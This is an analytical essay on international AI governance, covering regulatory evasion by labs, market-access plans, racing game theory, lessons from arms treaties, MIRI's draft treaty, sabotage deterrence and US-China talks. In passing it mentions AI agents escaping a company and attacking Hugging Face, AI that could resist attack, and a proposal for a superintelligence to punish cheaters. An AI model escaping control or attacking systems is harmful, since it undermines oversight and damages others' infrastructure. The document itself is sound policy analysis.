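Some companies have carried out threats to withhold products from places that regulate them. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation. It lost some European users but kept its laboratory. Withholding a product may do nothing to reduce existential risk, because the company still trains the model.

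A country may be unable to keep out the models of a company that has no presence there. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the company's open-weight models.

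Moving a whole frontier laboratory would be much harder than withdrawing a product. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas in protest at a state law, but a company that changes states is still under federal law. A laboratory that left the United States would need tens of thousands of chips, enough electricity to run them, and staff willing to emigrate. American export rules would still apply to the chips, and for some countries the laboratory would need a licence from the American government.

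Banks cannot easily escape their supervisors because governments made them depend on charters and central banks. Governments could make AI companies dependent in a similar way. For example, the United States could forbid cloud companies from renting more than a certain amount of computing power to a developer without a safety licence. OpenAI and Anthropic would find this rule hard to avoid because they rent nearly all their chips. Governments would need a different rule for developers that own their data centres.

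A country may still have some control over a company that has left. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. A government can also put pressure on founders through the relatives, property and former colleagues they often leave behind.

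Spreading the work across several countries would be easier, since large companies already have offices in many. This would help a company avoid rules on research staff more than rules on computers, because training still needs many chips that can communicate quickly, and the country where most of those chips are could impose conditions on their use.

Publishing the weights is the most convincing of Koonin's three escapes, because a company could do it in an afternoon and no government could reverse it. But a company that sells access to a closed model would be giving away its main product, so it would be unlikely to publish the weights just to avoid an audit, though someone who cared more about spreading the technology than about profit might.

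The United States has been inconsistent about applying export law to AI models themselves. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain Anthropic models, and in November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security removed most of the 2025 rule. Such controls could stop a company from openly sending its weights to a foreign office, but they would be less useful against an employee who copied the weights in secret.

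### Using market access against holdouts

Some proposals would combine the buying power of many countries to influence developers that none of them could influence alone. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. Under the plan, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies tested their models before release and submitted to independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on this agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

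The plan could work well for inexpensive precautions. A company that earns $10 billion a year in these countries would readily spend $25 million on tests to keep that income, using the cost that Astral Codex Ten assumed for American laws. But it might refuse a condition that slowed it down in a race for AGI. If it thought the winner would earn $1 trillion, and the delay reduced its chance of winning by two percentage points, it would expect to lose $20 billion by complying. Market access is therefore more likely to secure tests and audits than a long pause.

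Most of these countries would first have to pass the necessary laws. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

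The survey also found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. A safety institute could conclude that a model was dangerous and still have to let the company sell it. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how someone uses an AI system as what the system can do, so authorities would often have to wait for harm before they could act. Governments could fix this by giving their existing institutes the power to block sales, without building new laboratories or waiting for a treaty.

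In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed putting pressure on governments instead of companies. An international organisation would certify whether each country enforced common safety standards on its own developers. Member countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. Each government would still inspect its own companies, which might be easier to accept than giving foreign inspectors access to trade secrets.

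Certification would give a country a reason not to attract developers with weaker rules, because a laboratory that moved to an uncertified country could lose both its customers and its supply of chips. A similar system already exists for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls, and banks become reluctant to deal with them. Many countries have tightened their laws to get off its lists, but North Korea and Iran, which have less legitimate trade to lose, have remained on the blacklist for years.

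An import ban on goods made with AI would be harder to enforce than one on AI services. Customs officers who inspect a shipment of car parts can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design them. A chip ban would be easier to apply and would matter more to a developer, if the countries that make the chips took part.

Neither plan offers much protection from a secret military project. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate by supervising its companies strictly while its army built the same kind of system without outside inspection.

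## Whether rival states would accept common rules and keep them

Nobody can force the United States or China to stop a military AI project, so each will hold back only if it thinks doing so is in its interest. That depends on what it expects to gain by racing, how dangerous it thinks AGI is, and whether it trusts the other to hold back too.

### What each state stands to gain

Imagine two states that must each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it comes to dominate the other and gets 5 points, while the other gets none. If both race, they spend heavily, neither gains a secure lead, and each gets 1 point. The table shows the points for one of the states:

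| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gets more by racing. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, write that AI could significantly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Leaders who see AI only as a source of power face the choice in this table.

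Leaders who fear losing control of AGI face a different one. Suppose that any race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both states with −10 points, no matter which of them caused it. The average results are now:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 2 | −1.2 |

A state that races while its rival holds back now earns 2 points, less than the 3 it would earn by holding back too, so neither state has a reason to break an agreement it expects the other to keep. But a state that expects its rival to race is still better off racing, because it faces the danger either way and might as well try to win. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back.

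The more dangerous leaders think a race is, the less they need to trust their rival before holding back. In this example, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 77% if the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and falls to 8% if the chance is 50%. Frightened governments could therefore keep an agreement even if they could not verify it well, a possibility Koonin overlooks in arguing about verification. But if the chance of catastrophe is below about 13%, racing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to hold back.

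The typical AI researcher's estimate of 10% is below that threshold, but the threshold depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they scored it at −100 instead of −10, a chance of about 2% would be enough to make restraint stable.

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%, the second expects 4.25 points if it races alone, so it will break the agreement. The first can foresee this and will race too. The more optimistic government therefore determines what both do, as in the unilateralist's curse.

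Miotti argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government. This is true if nobody can control a superintelligence. But a president who trusts his own engineers to control one might conclude that his country does have an interest in building it, and might be especially reluctant to let a rival build one first.

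### What earlier treaties achieved

Four past treaties give a fair test of Koonin's rule that countries keep agreements only while this is cheap.

| Treaty | Who evaded it or stayed out | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Iraq | Inspectors searched the country after it lost the 1991 Gulf War |
| | North Korea | Inspectors' samples in 1992 did not match its declaration |
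| | Iran | An exile group named a secret site in 2002 |
| | Libya | Intelligence agencies followed its suppliers and intercepted a shipment in 2003 |
| | Syria | Israeli intelligence found a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Soviet Union | Two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Syria | It attacked a town with nerve gas in 2017 |
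| | Russia | Its opponents fell ill from a nerve agent in 2018 and 2020 |
| Kyoto Protocol, in force since 2005 | United States, Canada | The United States openly declined to ratify it, and Canada openly withdrew |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Philip Bleek counted about 30 countries that had at least explored building nuclear weapons, but only ten that had succeeded. Six of the ten had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Of the other four, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. North Korea is the only country that joined, cheated and built a bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

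One of the five cheats in the table succeeded. There may have been others that nobody caught, but none has tested a weapon. The inspectors had a poor record. Their measurements first exposed only North Korea, and spies, exiles and a war did more to uncover the rest. Inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear site regularly in the 1980s without noticing the secret programme.

Koonin says the treaty succeeded only where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular countries. Taiwan and South Korea are evidence for this, since they gave up their programmes largely because Washington threatened to withdraw its support. Complying was risky for both countries because they had dangerous neighbours. The United States made compliance safer by protecting its allies, and it made defiance riskier. The treaty helped by defining what counted as a violation and giving inspectors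 the right to check for one.

Miotti points out that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is weaker evidence that the treaty works, because the threat of retaliation is probably much of the reason.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, compares the proposal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons. AI chips, like uranium, are difficult to make secretly, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. The agreements between the superpowers are the closer comparison, because the AI treaty would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves. However, each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither could have won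 a war by hiding a few more, whereas a state that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage at once.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union exploited this. It signed in 1972 and almost immediately expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it until scientists from the programme defected, and Russia's president admitted it in 1992.

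The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical case for the critics of regulation. The United States kept the treaty, while the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale for about twenty years. The treaty did little to reduce the Soviet danger, though it may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes. The American government had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones, so the treaty was a small sacrifice, much smaller than giving up AGI would be.

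The Soviet case also shows how well a closed state can keep a secret. If each staff member had a 1% chance of exposing a project each year, as in the earlier example, a programme with only 1,000 staff would almost certainly be exposed within a year. The Soviet programme was many times larger and lasted far longer. Whistleblowers might therefore be much less useful in China than in California. Small teams can do research on AI methods in ordinary buildings, as they can with biological research, although training a large model still needs a great many chips.

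The Chemical Weapons Convention did better. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had checked the work. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but it kept enough sarin to kill more than 80 people in 2017. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, and a few months later a former Russian spy and his daughter nearly died in England from a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Russia denies responsibility. Both countries seem to have kept only a tiny part of their stockpiles, so the treaty greatly reduced the danger.

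Like chemicals, AI has peaceful uses that a treaty could leave alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals only as weapons, so inspectors can check ordinary factories without closing them. But chemical weapons were easy to give up because armies had found them of limited use. Members can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has, perhaps because governments fear similar demands in return. A hidden violation could be more dangerous with AI, since a single superintelligence might destroy a country, which a few tonnes of nerve gas can't do.

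Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when its emissions were far above its target, and China and other developing countries had no targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Yet Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully met their obligations. Some bought credits to do so, and others complied because their industries had collapsed after communism.

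The Kyoto Protocol failed mainly because it covered too few emissions, not because members cheated in secret. An AI treaty that demanded a lot of its members might fail in the same way, with the country closest to AGI refusing to join or leaving before it built AGI. Inspectors can catch violations, but they can't stop a government from withdrawing, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows on three months' notice.

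Together, the four treaties support a modified version of Koonin's rule. Countries often keep an agreement that harms their interests if someone with power over them makes breaking it worse for them. North Korea, Libya and Taiwan all faced stronger countries that could do this, with varying success. No country has that power over the United States or China, so an agreement between them would depend much more on their own fear of the danger.

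### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in 2025. They argue that the two leading countries, the United States and China, would both have to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

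The two countries would be the first members of the council running the agreement, and they could later admit others. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which officials would monitor, but smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

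Inspectors at monitored sites would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether a data centre was running an existing model or training a new one. The researchers hope that tamper-resistant features inside the chips could eventually replace some of these visits.

The treaty's research ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. MIRI's researchers say they dislike the ban but think it is necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview these people and protect any who reported violations. Inspectors could check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

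Countries that joined might receive security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling AI and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as mass unemployment.

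A serious weakness is that a member could break out of the agreement quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, so inspectors might have too little time to respond even if they saw the violation at once. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

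Two weeks is probably too pessimistic. China's chips are in many places, and a government that had halted research for years might not know how to build a superintelligence however many chips it had. The research ban therefore slows the spread of better methods and also gives other countries time to react. The draft acknowledges that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, because a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. It keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

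The United States would give up more than China by agreeing to a halt, because it would lose its lead. MIRI's researchers admit this, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk. That expectation is the weakest part of the proposal, because well-informed people still disagree enormously about how large the risk is. The researchers also propose a series of smaller steps, starting with exchanges of information. Governments could take the early steps without believing in the danger, but those steps alone would not stop anyone from racing.

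### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, move on to open attacks on the power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. No country would make the attempt, because it would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the great powers to some extent.

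The proposal has one large advantage over a treaty, which is that nobody has to sign anything and no leader has to believe that AI could escape control. Leaders only need to fear a rival who controls a superintelligence.

In the first payoff table, where there was no danger of catastrophe, a state that raced alone got 5 points. Suppose successful sabotage cut this to 1. The state would then do better to hold back if it thought sabotage was more than 50% likely to succeed. To succeed, the rival must notice the project in time and then stop it. If it had a 70% chance of noticing and a 70% chance of then stopping the work, the overall chance would be 49%, slightly too low to deter the state.

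Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that threats of sabotage would be much less clear and reliable than nuclear ones. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody agrees on when an AI project becomes threatening enough to attack. A government that attacked too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while one that waited too long might find that the rival's AI could already defend itself. An attack may also only delay the project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. A developer with a copy of its model's weights could resume work in another data centre.

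Sabotage could also start a wider war. Israel could bomb a Syrian reactor without much fear of retaliation, but a Chinese missile aimed at a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Threats of sabotage are therefore more credible against a small holdout than between the two countries most likely to build AGI. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to lead to war, but a government that keeps them secret may find it harder to convince anyone that it will use them.

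A treaty could remedy part of this. If governments had agreed on a specific limit to the computation used to train an AI system, a rival could say in advance what it would do if someone exceeded it. Sabotage would then be a way to enforce common rules, much as it is in the last stage of MIRI's proposal, and governments would be less likely to attack each other by mistake.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes relying on a future superintelligence to punish cheating. Companies and countries would publicly declare that anyone who breaks a widely accepted agreement on AI should lose more than they gain. The superintelligence would learn of the declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward its creators for cheating, or even punish them. People tempted to cheat would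 know this beforehand and expect to gain less from winning.

The plan costs almost nothing and requires no inspectors. It also applies to secret projects, because a developer can't easily hide from the AI it is building, even if it hides from every government. But the threat only works on people who expect to build an AI with a sense of fairness. A dictator would want one that obeyed him and did not care about his broken promises. Manheim replies that such an AI would be too untrustworthy for a sensible person to build, but the plan is meant for people whose judgement is already in doubt. He claims only that the plan would shift incentives a little. Safety researchers may also be uneasy about encouraging a superintelligence to punish people.

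### A general agreement or narrow ones

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues from history for broad arms control between the United States and China. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic has called for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the American government says it wants global dominance in AI. Ferguson thinks that it is rational for China's leaders to fear this and that they may act before the American lead becomes decisive.

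Ferguson, drawing on the work of Eyck Freymann, suggests that China could take control of Taiwan's trade without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. China might then also gain control of TSMC's chip factories. If an American policy of staying ahead provoked such a crisis, it could cause America to lose its lead. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, adds in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China's dependence on foreign trade gives it more to lose from attacking Taiwan. He therefore opposes cutting economic ties completely, though he would still keep militarily useful technology from China.

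Ferguson wants a quick move to détente, the easing of tension that the superpowers reached in the 1970s. He expects this to also calm the race between American companies, because they would no longer have to beat China. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, a shorter version for The Free Press, he writes that AI needs the sort of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War.

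His own comparison suggests that this could be difficult to get in time. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The main agreements came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had terrified both sides, and the first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the two countries' arsenals were roughly equal. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China might agree only after China has caught up or an accident has frightened them both, and an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody to negotiate.

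Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty would be futile and would limit agreements to a few uses of AI, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also mentions Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues, who think past arms control is not a very good template and would instead organise friendly countries to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

The United Nations has long discussed one of Koonin's narrow subjects, lethal weapons without meaningful human control. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, interviewed Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who traced the discussion back to 2013. More than a decade later there is still no binding treaty, and the effort to negotiate one recently suffered a setback. Narrowing the subject is evidently not enough to secure a treaty if armies want the weapon. Governments might find it easier to agree not to attack each other's nuclear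 command systems, because every nuclear power would be safer if all of them kept the promise.

Narrow agreements would also not address the largest danger. A treaty against AI-designed pathogens would not stop a company from accidentally building an AGI with the wrong goals. Suppose a narrow agreement had a 50% chance of success and would remove 2% of the existential risk, while a broad one had a 5% chance and would remove half. The broad one would reduce the risk two and a half times as much on average, though it would probably fail. Governments can pursue both unless pushing for the broad agreement disrupts talks on the narrow one.

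Koonin is pessimistic about a broad treaty mainly because it is hard to check what others are doing. Martin and Kelly (2026) disagree. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security, they argue that governments can constrain both the development and the use of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, countries could agree on supervised development without having to choose between a complete halt and a few narrow bans. The evidence on detection gives their claim some support for large data centres but much less for small sites or research that needs few chips. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also in Just Security, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the industry's warnings justify urgent international legal work.

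Aviation offers a model for supervising AI development. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from a newsletter of the United Nations Foundation, points out that nuclear technology began in secret, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Governments began to negotiate a system of common aviation safety rules in Chicago in 1944. The rules have since adapted from propeller planes to jets that land themselves, and airlines now carry 5 billion passengers a year. An agency modelled on aviation's could set standards for testing AI models and reporting accidents. This approach suits safety practices that everybody finds useful, as in aviation, where no country can gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by skipping inspections. It offers less help when a government thinks caution will deprive it of a decisive victory.

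Some people doubt that rivalry between two states is the main problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If AGI mainly spread destructive power, the United States and China could fully comply with an agreement and still be in danger from others. They might also have a stronger shared interest, since neither would want terrorists to have such power.

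### Where governments stand

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

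A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful even between governments that intend to keep racing. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, China might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, if China believed it. But the channel would not change either government's incentives to race.

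China has presented itself as a supporter of international AI governance. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for cooperation and opposed barriers to other countries' development of AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ferguson notes that the head of China's security ministry has recently called for more work to prevent risks from frontier technologies. These statements suggest that Chinese leaders take some dangers seriously, but none of them is a promise to limit training, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in objecting to export controls.

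The American president opposes binding rules on AI even at home, though support in Congress is greater. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects bipartisan majorities for stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling. He thinks these measures would improve America's position if it ever sought a treaty with China. America could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. But the controls could also convince China that America wanted to keep it weak, and make it less willing to let inspectors in.

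The president would have to negotiate a formal treaty, and the Senate would then have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if every senator votes. Democrats will have 56 seats, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. Public opinion is less of an obstacle than Koonin expected. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow its development. Supporting a slowdown in a poll is easier than accepting a delay to a cure for cancer, but a politician who supported an agreement would not be going against public opinion.

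Other countries have made more ambitious proposals. According to [Re]Group Playbook, almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September mentioned AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention. Singapore proposed a framework convention, which would normally set out general principles and leave the details for later. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should remain under human direction and control. It urged governments to build on existing arrangements and to consider whether the world needs a new AI institution.

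Dwan told Goldberg that rich and poor countries in particular have very different ideas of what makes AI dangerous. A government that worries mostly about being left behind may see a limit on training as a way to keep it behind. Supporters of a treaty would therefore probably have to offer such countries a share of AI's benefits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did by promising its members help with nuclear power.

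The next large meeting is the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr want the countries in their market-access plan to set "red lines" there that no frontier developer may cross. Earlier summits produced voluntary declarations. The United States and China both signed the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, but the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. Without American and Chinese support, a red line would not bind the two governments or any laboratory that either of them ran in secret.
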